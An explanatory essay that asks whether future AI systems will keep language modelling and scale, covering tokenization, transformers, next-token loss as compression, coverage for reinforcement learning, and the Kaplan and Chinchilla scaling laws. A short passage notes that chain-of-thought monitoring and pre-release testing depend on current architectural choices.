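# Will future AI systems keep language modelling and scale, and which parts might they drop?

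## The parts of a present-day system and what it means to keep one

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Companies build their most capable AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by fitting such a network to an enormous quantity of human writing and then training it further to answer questions, write programs and carry out tasks.

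Most forecasts concern two parts of this recipe, language modelling and scale. Language modelling means training a model to assign probabilities to text, in whatever order or unit. Scale refers to the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the computation used for training, and the computation used each time the model runs. Many researchers expect both to survive in later systems. But a working system has many other parts, and engineers replace them at very different speeds, so each part needs a separate forecast.

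### One sentence through the system

A network computes with numbers, so before it can process a sentence such as "The glass fell off the table and broke," a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens (often whole words, sometimes fragments) and replaces each with an index number. The usual method is byte pair encoding, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) teaches as the first step of building a model. Byte pair encoding starts from single characters or bytes and keeps merging the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. A bigger vocabulary means fewer tokens per text, but the model has more entries to learn, many of them rare.

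The network then looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each vector has 7,168 numbers. At this point the vector for "glass" is the same whether the text is about a drinking glass or a window pane.

The layers add context to each token's vector. Nearly all of these systems use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and each transformer layer has two parts. In these models, the first part, attention, lets each position draw information from earlier ones, so the vector at "and" can come to carry the fact that a glass has fallen. The second part is a sub-network that transforms each vector on its own. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 of these layers. In each layer, the second part is a "mixture of experts", a set of many small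 networks of which only a few switch on for a given token. The model therefore uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, about 3%, to process any one token.

From the last vector the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose it gives "broke" a probability of 0.5. The training text supplies the true next token, and the loss, the penalty that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. Here that is 0.69; had the model given "broke" only 0.05, the loss would have been 3.0. Over a text of $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ the average is

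$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Gradient descent, an automatic procedure, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers $L$, and repeats this over the whole training text. This training is called next-token prediction, the usual form of language modelling, and its first long stage is called pretraining. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an openly released model that was pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens. The model was then trained on about 100 billion more, weighted towards science and reasoning, and two further stages increased the text it can take in at once from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000.

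A base model only predicts text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, says that "a base model does not answer you." Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common in human text. Post-training turns the predictor into something useful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good responses to instructions. In preference tuning, they show it pairs of its own answers, marked with the one that people preferred. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks and a program checks the results, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the correct one or code passes its tests.

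Developers arrange these stages in different ways. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to build the open Olmo 3 models, describes a shared base model that is first fine-tuned on worked reasoning. The model then splits into an instruction-following version and a reasoning version, each with its own preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

In use, the model picks a token from its probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again. Given a hard question, a reasoning model writes intermediate steps as ordinary text, called its chain of thought, before answering. Each new token requires another pass through the layers, so longer reasoning means more computation on the question. None of this changes the weights. Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) quotes Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind,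 describing today's models as "kind of frozen and put out into the world". If a user corrects a mistake, the correction lasts only for that conversation unless the surrounding software saves it as text and feeds it back in later.

### Four fates

A component is any separable part of how a system is built. Later systems can keep it in a central role, keep it there in a changed form, demote it to a minor role, or drop it. The short history of neural language systems includes an example of each.

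The learned word vector is one part that has clearly been kept. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues used it in their 2003 neural language model, and the lookup described above is the same idea with longer lists.

Attention began in 2014 as an aid to translation networks that processed a sentence one word at a time. The transformer made it the core of the design, and it has kept changing since. In most layers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller model in *DeepSeek-V4*, attention works on a record of the earlier text that is compressed by a factor of 4 in some layers and 128 in others. In the layers that compress by a factor of 4, each position attends to only 512 of the compressed entries.

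DeepSeek again provides a recent example of demotion. Its V4 models were pretrained with an extra module that predicts one token further ahead. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) leaves that module out of the main pretraining run. DeepSeek instead trains a separate add-on afterwards that only drafts tokens for the main model to check, so predicting further ahead now speeds up generation but is no longer part of how the main model learns.

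Developers have dropped next-sentence prediction, the task of guessing whether one passage followed another in the original text. Google trained its 2018 model BERT partly on this task. A year later, Facebook researchers removed it in a model called RoBERTa and found that performance held up or improved.

Whether the DeepSeek case counts as dropping a component or only demoting it also depends on whether we define the component as the module or as its function. Language modelling is similarly hard to classify. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that the stages after general pretraining have started to match and overtake it as the most compute-intensive part of training. Predicting human text therefore already takes up a smaller share of computation, but a stage can use little compute and still be indispensable. A better test is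 how a system with the same budget performs without that stage, and every pipeline described above still begins with text prediction.

### Lasting is different from being enough

Persistence is the claim that future systems will contain an ingredient, and sufficiency is the claim that more of that ingredient is all they need. People arguing about language models often confuse the two, usually because "language models are a dead end" can mean that either claim is false.

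Asked about the limits of large language models in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis said he was sure that large foundation models would be the key component of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human cognitive abilities across the board. He was less sure whether they would be "a key component or the only component". When pressed, he sided with those who expect to need one or two more big innovations, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. In an older interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he similarly called better predictive models necessary but probably insufficient, and wanted to add planning and search. However, "foundation model" is a wider term than "language model" and would include a network trained mostly on video, so his view does not necessarily mean that future systems will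 keep language modelling.

Genewein and colleagues go further on the second claim, reading the field as having a relatively broad consensus that the present recipe, as it stands, will not reach human-level AGI. They divide the possible remedies into evolutions and paradigm shifts. Evolutions, such as longer working memory or learning after release, build on the existing recipe, and large research communities already work on them. Paradigm shifts, such as a new architecture or pretraining by reinforcement learning, would replace a fundamental part of the recipe, and the report describes them as nearly impossible to predict. Someone who expects only evolutions can therefore believe that the present recipe is insufficient and still expect it to persist.

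An ingredient might also be enough for human-level AI and still disappear, because somebody finds a more efficient way to build it. So evidence that language models keep improving does not by itself show whether they will last.

### The argument for persistence

Put as premises, the case runs as follows.

1. Training a network to predict human text yields general skills cheaply.
2. More scale keeps improving those skills.
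3. A rival must beat a large installed base of hardware, software, expertise and money.
4. Therefore the most capable systems of the next several years will contain both language modelling and scale.

The fullest published argument of this kind is in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which assumes that the current paradigm will continue and defends that assumption for about five years, to 2030. Three of its six claims concern scale: that computation, data and better algorithms drove past progress, that all three can plausibly keep growing at recent rates, and that this growth will keep producing gains. Hassabis has since been slightly less optimistic about the last claim. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he finds that scaling still produces gains, though somewhat smaller ones than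 at the start. That is compatible with premise 2, which requires gains but not constant ones.

The other three claims are about rival approaches. The cost of training leading models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year between 2016 and 2024, or roughly a thousandfold in total. Developers planned that spending around the current approach, and a labour force has trained for it. While the approach keeps delivering, investors have little reason to fund slower and riskier research. Finally, the paper identifies no alternative, mature or early-stage, that comes close. It acknowledges that if each new model costs several times more than the last, the reward for finding a cheaper method grows too, but concludes that the current approach will still attract the vast majority of research investment.

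This is good evidence for scale and weaker evidence for language modelling. The paper defines the current paradigm very broadly, as learning and search that use growing computation and data. Its two examples of a true alternative are systems that hardly learn and emulations of human brains. A giant network trained on video and robot experience, with no human text, would therefore count as a continuation of the current paradigm. It would also run on much the same chips and need many of the same engineers. Premise 3 therefore supports the survival of text prediction only to the extent that the installed base is specific to text, and a good part of it isn't.

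For that reason, the argument depends more heavily on premise 1. "Why predicting human text teaches so much" tests that premise directly, and "Learning from experience and video instead of human text" tests it against the most serious competing source of skill. "Why larger scale has kept paying" examines premise 2. Four sections test premise 3, each on parts of the system that have challengers: "Predicting one token at a time, from left to right", "The transformer and the tokenizer", "Reasoning written out in words" and "Training once and then freezing the weights". "How to forecast which parts will last" covers the step from the premises to the forecast in line 4.

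### Why safety researchers ask

People who study the failures of today's models hope to learn something about future ones. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Samuel Bowman*, from his time as an assistant professor at New York University, Bowman found it plausible that more powerful systems "could share building blocks in common with current technology". He thought this made it especially worthwhile to look for dangerous or surprising failures in current systems. The claim is modest because it requires some shared parts but doesn't require language models to be sufficient for building those future systems.

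The idea goes back at least to GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The essay *scaling hypothesis* took GPT-3 as a sign that large networks trained on raw data would become vital components of later systems, even though it considered GPT itself an old and flawed design. By 2021, safety researchers were suggesting that language models would never become capable enough to be dangerous if returns to scale faded early, but that several safety proposals would become practical if they didn't. One was to extract a representation of human values from a model trained on human writing. Proposals like this depend on language modelling in particular, because a system never trained on human text would contain much less to extract.

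Not everyone thought the bet was a good one. *How I’m thinking about GPT-N* questioned whether even more people should work on aligning transformers, partly because so many already did, and partly because transformers may mostly interpolate between examples and struggle to find theories that extrapolate.

By 2023 the discussion had turned to how developers would make agents out of language models. One route was scaffolding, ordinary software that prompts a model, collects its output and passes it to the next step, leaving a record that people can read. The other was to train the model itself to act as an agent, which stores that ability in weights that nobody can easily read. Some safety researchers urged developers to prefer scaffolding. Developers have since done both, and the training stages after pretraining have grown in the way that Genewein and colleagues describe. Present-day systems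 therefore keep the language model but have lost some of the transparency that made it attractive to safety researchers.

If progress within the current paradigm stalls, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicts that its safety plans would fail "relatively gracefully", because the dangerous systems would not arrive either. But many of those plans would no longer be appropriate if a new paradigm replaced the current one, even though they would be needed then.

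Smaller changes also matter, because safety methods depend on particular parts. A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought works only if the model reasons in text. Testing before release is most informative when users get the same weights the testers had, and a system that kept learning after release would begin to drift from its test results on the first day.

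## Why predicting human text teaches so much

According to Premise 1 of the argument for persistence, a network gains general skills efficiently by learning to predict human text. It isn't obvious why this should work, since training only lowers the average loss and doesn't target skills directly. The case for language modelling depends on how closely the loss tracks the abilities people want, which is easier to examine when the loss is measured in bits.

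### Loss as code length

The loss described earlier is the cross-entropy, which is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A token to which the model gave probability $p$ adds $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, and the loss for a text is the sum over its tokens. A token with probability 1/2 adds 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 adds 3 bits, because it takes three yes-or-no answers to single out one of eight equally likely options.

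Suppose the training text contains "The capital of Australia is Canberra." A model that has learned only the grammar and the topic might spread its probability evenly over eight Australian cities, which gives it a loss of 3 bits on "Canberra". A model that has learned the fact and gives Canberra a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.07 bits. After "37 + 48 =", a model that spreads its probability evenly over the 90 two-digit numbers has a loss of 6.5 bits on "85", while a model that can add has a loss close to zero. Learning a procedure for adding lowers the loss on every sum in the training text, whereas memorising an answer lowers it on only one.

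Learning to add reduces the loss only slightly, though. If one token in a thousand depends on a sum, the average loss falls by about 0.006 bits per token. Spelling, punctuation and stock phrases account for far more, so a model can achieve most of the possible reduction without learning to add.

In a 2023 interview quoted in The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the optimistic view that predicting the next token *well* means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". The essay *On the future of language models* argues that predicting text is harder than writing it, because a predictor has to infer from the words so far who is probably writing and what such a person would say next, while an author only has to produce their own next sentence.

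### Prediction and compression

Arithmetic coding turns any model that predicts text into a program that compresses it without loss. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part belonging to the actual token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on. If the first token had probability 1/2 and the second 1/4, the remaining interval is 1/8 wide, and about three binary digits are enough to specify a point inside it. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text. The length of the compressed file is within a bit or two of the model's total log loss in bits.

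A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If it needs $L$ extra bits to store a continuation, we can assign that continuation a probability of $2^{-L}$. Minimising cross-entropy is therefore the same task as minimising the size of the compressed file.

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues tested how far this goes with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that DeepMind had trained on websites, books and code. They compressed one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The language models worked on pieces of 2,048 bytes, while the conventional programs in this table had the whole file. The table shows compressed size as a percentage of the original.

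| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general-purpose) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

(The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla better figures, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.)

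Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, although its training data was text. Its weights stayed fixed, so it must have picked up the patterns in each sample from the bytes it had already read. The small transformer had the same training objective but made image and speech files more than twice as large. The general ability therefore required a bigger model and broader text as well as the prediction objective.

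The result on Wikipedia is less impressive than it looks, because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia and the model may have memorised some of it. A fair measure of compression also has to include the compressor's size, since a compressor could otherwise just store the text. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so one gigabyte of text compressed with it comes to 14,008% of the original size once the model is included. An alternative, prequential coding, uses the model's loss on each passage before training on it as the passage's compressed size, and adds the size of the training program instead of the weights. Delétang and colleagues did not use it because both sender and receiver would have to train the model.

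*Know Your Limits* (2025) describes large language models as by far the most effective compressors of language. But the equivalence between prediction and compression is a mathematical fact about the training objective, and it doesn't establish whether a model that compresses better will also do better in an exam.

### Compression and benchmark scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, looked for that link in 31 public models. They collected web pages, GitHub code and mathematics papers, choosing the newest text they could to limit memorisation. They then measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode the text. They used characters rather than tokens because the models split text into tokens differently. They compared the results with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics.

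The points fell almost on a straight line. The correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each area, and the line missed the actual scores by about 3 percentage points. The fit was much weaker when the text did not match the skill, such as when the researchers compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages. They also left the Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because those models had apparently seen benchmark questions in training. The correlation cannot show that lower loss causes better scores, because a developer with more money and expertise tends to achieve both.

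Later work supports the link but suggests it is a curve rather than a straight line. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the coding comparison with newer models in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, and the relation disappeared. It returned as a curve after they added more programming languages and kinds of task, and briefly trained every model to answer in the expected format. The correlation between bits per character and the logarithm of the score was −0.956. Each equal reduction in bits therefore multiplies the score by the same factor, so a reduction late in development raises the score by more points than the same reduction early on. The fits for single tasks were clearly worse.

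Other attempts to predict skills from loss have done badly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), a meta-analysis of existing data, found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experimental setting could change the trend completely.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that may explain part of the disagreement. Models trained on the same data have equal capabilities when their loss is equal, even if their sizes, architectures and tokenizers differ. Loss is therefore a good way to compare models trained on the same text, but it is poor for choosing which text to train on. Huang's models came from different developers with different data, but much of that data was probably similar material from the web.

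### Can surface statistics explain the low loss?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of the approach, wrote in a 2023 paper quoted in The New Atlantis that language models work on "fossilized" outputs of human language. He thinks they compute statistics about which words occur together, and cannot understand anything because they lack a model of the world.

The compression figures give some support to this. Gzip looks for repeated strings and has no knowledge of any subject, yet it reduces Wikipedia to 32% of its size. The transformer with 3.2 million parameters, far too small to store much of an encyclopedia, reaches 17%, helped somewhat by training on the first tenth of the file. This tiny model therefore cuts the size by 83%, compared with 92% for Chinchilla. Most of the reduction in loss comes from regularities close to the surface of the text, and knowledge has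 to account for the small remainder.

The best-known early evidence on the other side comes from OpenAI. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads text one step at a time and updates an internal state. The reviews were not labelled as favourable or unfavourable during this training, but one of the network's 4,096 internal units learned to track the difference. A simple threshold on this "sentiment neuron" classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, and using all 4,096 units raised accuracy only to 92.88%.

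The researchers also fixed the unit at a positive or negative value while the network was writing reviews. The reviews mostly praised or criticised the product accordingly. This is stronger evidence than the classification score because it shows that the network used the unit to make its predictions.

But sentiment is fairly easy to detect from words and short phrases. A classifier based on short word sequences had already reached 91.87% on the same film reviews. On a large set of Yelp reviews, a linear classifier that used phrases of up to five words scored 95.64%, slightly ahead of the network's 95.22%. The experiment shows that prediction can create an abstract variable nobody specified, but not that the variable captures much that phrase counts would miss.

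Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, measured what a network's internal vectors retain. They divided the information the vectors carry about upcoming text by the information they carry about preceding text. A high ratio means the network has discarded detail that is useless for prediction. Across six families of open models, those with higher ratios tended to do better on six benchmarks. This suggests that the models learn selectively, which a store of copied phrases would not do. However, most of the estimates cover single tokens and the rest cover short runs of tokens, so they cannot show whether a network follows a long argument.

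Arithmetic is a cleaner test in principle. There are roughly $10^{20}$ ways to pair two ten-digit numbers, so no model can memorise all the sums, and a low loss on fresh examples requires some procedure for adding. But each token gets only one pass through the network, and *On the future of language models* argues that this leaves little room for calculation. For example, even a very strong model would probably fail to give the remainder when a 352-digit number is divided by a 219-digit one if it had to answer at once. Writing out the steps relaxes this limit by spreading the calculation over more tokens.

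The objection is therefore right about most of the loss, but prediction does sometimes produce something deeper. The objection is also a stronger reason to doubt that language modelling is enough on its own than to doubt that future systems will keep it, because a model with patchy understanding can still be the best available foundation for further training.

### Four reasons to keep language modelling

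Four reasons favour building on language models. They support using text as data, prediction as an objective, and language as an interface. A future system could keep any one of these without the other two.

The first reason is that text is dense with human knowledge and reasoning. People have already observed the world, picked out what matters and written down arguments about it, so a model can learn the results from their writing.

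Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, tried to measure this density. They split the information in a dataset into noise, which a model with a given computing budget cannot predict, and structure that it can learn, which they call epiplexity. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. When they compared web text, chess games and small images, text had the most learnable structure and images the least. More than 99% of the information in the images was noise, such as exact pixel values. Text also came first when they used published scaling laws to estimate the figures for a trillion tokens.

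This is a reason to keep text as data, but part of the gap comes from how developers present images to a model, since encoding images in larger learned units significantly raised their measured structure. Learnable structure also isn't necessarily useful for any particular task.

Imitation also has a limit. *On the future of language models* predicts that progress from imitation alone will slow near the best human performance, because the target is what humans write. Later training can go further, since a program that checks answers will reward a correct one even if no human has written it. The supply of good text may also run short, which weakens the case for relying on text alone.

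The second reason is that prediction needs no labels, because each token in a text is the correct prediction for the tokens before it. The 7.1 trillion tokens in Instella-MoE's main pretraining run supplied about 7.1 trillion training targets without anyone labelling them. Radford's network shows the benefit. On a standard set of film-review sentences, it matched some earlier systems with as few as a dozen labelled examples and beat all of them with a few hundred.

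But predicting the next frame of a video or the next instant of a recording needs no labels either. The lack of labels is therefore a reason to train models by prediction, but hardly a reason to train them on text. If it is a reason to expect language modelling to last, it is an equally good reason to expect video models to take over.

Predicting text gives a model feedback on every token, which is an advantage over learning from rewards. Like prediction, learning from rewards needs no human label for each attempt when a program does the checking. But a pass-or-fail result carries at most 1 bit of information, however many tokens the attempt took, and averages only 0.08 bits if the model succeeds 1% of the time.

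Even so, the model with the lowest prediction loss isn't always the most useful. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games written in two different orders. The model trained on one order had a worse training loss, but after further training it was clearly better at identifying which side was ahead in a position.

The third reason is that language is the interface to people, code and tools. Users give instructions in words, programs are text, and most software accepts typed commands. This is the weakest of the four reasons to keep language modelling at the centre, because a system could learn mainly from video or from its own experience and use a smaller language component to communicate. Language modelling would then be demoted but probably not dropped, since a component that turns internal states into fluent sentences must have learned which sentences are likely.

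How much this matters depends on the job. A robot that stacks shelves needs language only to receive orders. Most of a programmer's or lawyer's work consists of text, so for those jobs the interface argument merges with the argument about data.

### A starting point for reinforcement learning

The fourth reason is that a pretrained model gives reinforcement learning a usable start. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and a problem has one correct answer, 20 tokens long. A model that chooses tokens at random finds it with probability

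$$\left(\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{20} = 10^{-100}.$$

No computer will ever make enough attempts to find a correct answer by chance. Even if a billion billion different wordings of the answer counted as correct, the odds would improve only to $10^{-82}$. The program that checks the answers would return "wrong" every time, and the model would have nothing to learn from.

If a pretrained model succeeds 1% of the time and makes 16 attempts at each problem, it earns at least one reward on about 15% of the problems, so training can begin. Over 20 tokens, a success rate of 1% requires an average probability of only about 0.79 for each correct token.

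Code length is another way to measure this gap. An answer with a code length of $b$ bits takes about $2^b$ attempts to find. The correct answer's code length is 332 bits under the random model and 6.6 bits under the pretrained model. Each bit that pretraining removes halves the expected number of attempts.

This also shows why the average loss can mislead. One model might have a loss of 6.6 bits on the correct answer to every problem, while another has a loss of 1 bit on three quarters of the problems and 23.6 bits on the rest. Their averages are about equal. With a thousand attempts per problem, the first model solves nearly every problem, but the second fails on nearly all of the harder quarter, where each problem would take it about 13 million attempts.

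Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, built a theory around this difference. Their measure, the coverage profile, is the share of responses that the model makes at least $N$ times less likely than the training data does:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ a response drawn from the data. A low value is good, because it means that the model neglects few of the responses it should be able to give. They prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for a simple method to work: draw $N$ answers and keep the one that scores best. For reinforcement learning the evidence is less complete, though earlier studies found that success with this simple method is a strong indication of how well reinforcement learning will go.

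They also find that next-token prediction improves coverage as a side effect and that, under their assumptions, coverage improves faster than the loss. One intuition is that the logarithm makes the loss large when the model gives a very low probability to a response in the training text. A probability of one in a million, for example, adds about 20 bits to the loss.

In their experiment, small models learned a reasoning task on graphs. Average loss kept falling during training, but coverage sometimes got worse, so the version with the lowest loss was not the best one to continue from. A small task like this illustrates the theory but can't establish how often the problem arises in full-sized training runs.

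This reason supports text and prediction together, at least for tasks whose solutions are text. It applies only if the training data already contain good responses with a reasonable probability, which Chen and colleagues state as an assumption. Pretraining on text helps much less with skills that people rarely write down.

Pretraining could stay indispensable even as later stages use a larger share of the computation, because it has to raise the chance of success from practically zero to perhaps 1%. Training with rewards can then produce much of the remaining improvement.

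Some systems don't need human data to get started. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, reached superhuman strength without learning from human games. Every game of chess or Go ends in a result, so even random play produces useful rewards. But random tokens almost never form a working program or a valid proof, so a model that began by producing them would get almost no reward to learn from. A replacement for text pretraining would have to solve this problem another way, for example with tasks graded so finely that even very poor attempts earn different scores.

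## Why larger scale has kept paying

Premise 2 of the argument for persistence is that more scale keeps improving a language model's skills. Most of the evidence concerns the loss, which falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters and training text. Developers can fit this curve to small models to estimate how well a large one will do before paying to train it. But the curve flattens as models grow, and "scale" covers several quantities that have grown at very different rates.

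### A formula for the loss

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When data and training compute were not limiting, each doubling of a model's parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The loss followed similar power laws in data and training compute, falling by a fixed percentage with each doubling of either. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

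The gains from scale have been unusually predictable for software, which made large investments easier to justify. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) describes how OpenAI forecast a key measure of GPT-4's performance from small models that together used about 0.1% of the resources GPT-4 did.

Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that, with ten times the compute, developers should make the model 5.5 times bigger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers then trained very large models on fairly little data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

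Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that this advice was wrong. The mistake came partly from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights and normally shrinks towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which made training on smaller amounts of data look less effective than it was. When Hoffmann's team matched the schedule to each run, they found it best to increase parameters and data in equal proportion.

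Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss per token, using natural logarithms, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because a writer often could have chosen several words. The second term is the penalty for a network of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training. $A$ and $B$ set how large the penalties are, and the exponents $a$ and $b$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. The fit gave $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$.

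To test the equal-growth rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, the model from the compression experiments, on about the same compute as Gopher. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model a quarter of the size can see about four times as much text for the same cost. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla the formula gives

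$$1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94.$$

The table repeats the calculation for Gopher and for two larger models that scale up both of Chinchilla's numbers.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 300 billion | 0.9 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
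| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Gopher's data penalty is almost five times its size penalty, so most of its remaining loss came from training on too little text. As expected, Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, and it needed less compute to run.

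The lower rows show diminishing returns. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the data takes a hundred times the compute and lowers the loss by 0.12. The next hundredfold increase in compute lowers it by only 0.06. Each hundredfold increase roughly halves the part of the loss that scale can remove.

The loss is an average per token, so these small gains compound over a long text. Over 1,000 tokens, a loss that is 0.12 lower means the model assigns the whole text a probability about $10^{53}$ times higher. A model can also gain a new skill, such as arithmetic, while its loss falls only slightly. Bowman stresses that developers cannot predict which skills they will get. On BIG-Bench, a collection of 202 language tasks, scores on individual tasks rose gradually, jumped, stayed flat or fell as models grew.

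### How secure the curve is

The constants are less certain than the general shape. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from the colours in a published chart. Hoffmann's formula fitted these points badly. It also implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind's two other methods implied about 20, which is roughly what Chinchilla used. One of DeepMind's lead authors later confirmed that the main cause was the fitting program stopping too early. Rounding in the published exponents made the fit worse.

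The new fit restores the ratio of 20 and gives $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $a = 0.348$ and $b = 0.366$. With these constants Chinchilla's loss is 1.97, and ten times the parameters and data would bring it to 1.89, an improvement of 0.09 instead of 0.12. The higher floor, $E$, has a larger effect on the estimate for unlimited scale, which could remove only 0.16 from Chinchilla's loss instead of the 0.25 implied by Hoffmann's constants. Nobody can observe the floor directly, so the formula is much more useful for predicting the effect of the next tenfold increase than where scaling ends.

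Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines Kaplan's version with Hoffmann's. On one large set of training runs, the combined version cut prediction error for larger models by about two thirds, but it had almost no advantage in the furthest extrapolations.

Researchers also haven't agreed on an explanation for the power law. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) traces it to two statistical properties of human language. In another account, prediction consists of many separate skills, some needed less often than others. Bigger models learn rarer skills, and each additional skill reduces the average loss by less because it is needed less often.

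Other researchers have found power laws in networks trained on random walks through artificial graphs, which lack the structure of human language. This suggests that a developer could drop language modelling and still benefit from scale, although perhaps at a different rate. If the power law did depend on language, scale might help much less for a system trained on other data.

### Two arguments that go beyond the formula

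The formula describes one family of models trained in one way. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a much broader argument for scale in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He starts from the falling price of computation, which gives researchers far more of it within a few years than they planned for. He then makes four claims about the history of AI:

1. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their systems.
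2. This always helps in the short term.
3. In the long run it stops helping and even gets in the way.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which uses more computation for search and learning.

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Sutton concludes that general methods that can use ever more computation work best by a large margin.

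Four fields chosen in hindsight can't establish a law. Genewein and colleagues also point out that giving brute-force search more computation fails in nearly every realistic problem, including chess, one of the four. Programs also need good ways to decide which possibilities to ignore. Sutton could reply that programs can learn what to ignore, as they did in Go, but somebody still has to invent a method that learns this efficiently.

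The lesson also supports scale far more than it supports language modelling. Sutton wants systems that can discover things as people do, rather than ones that contain what people have already discovered. A model trained on human writing fits his preference for general learning methods, but much of its ability comes from discoveries people have written down. Someone who accepts the argument could easily expect AI systems to drop their reliance on human text next.

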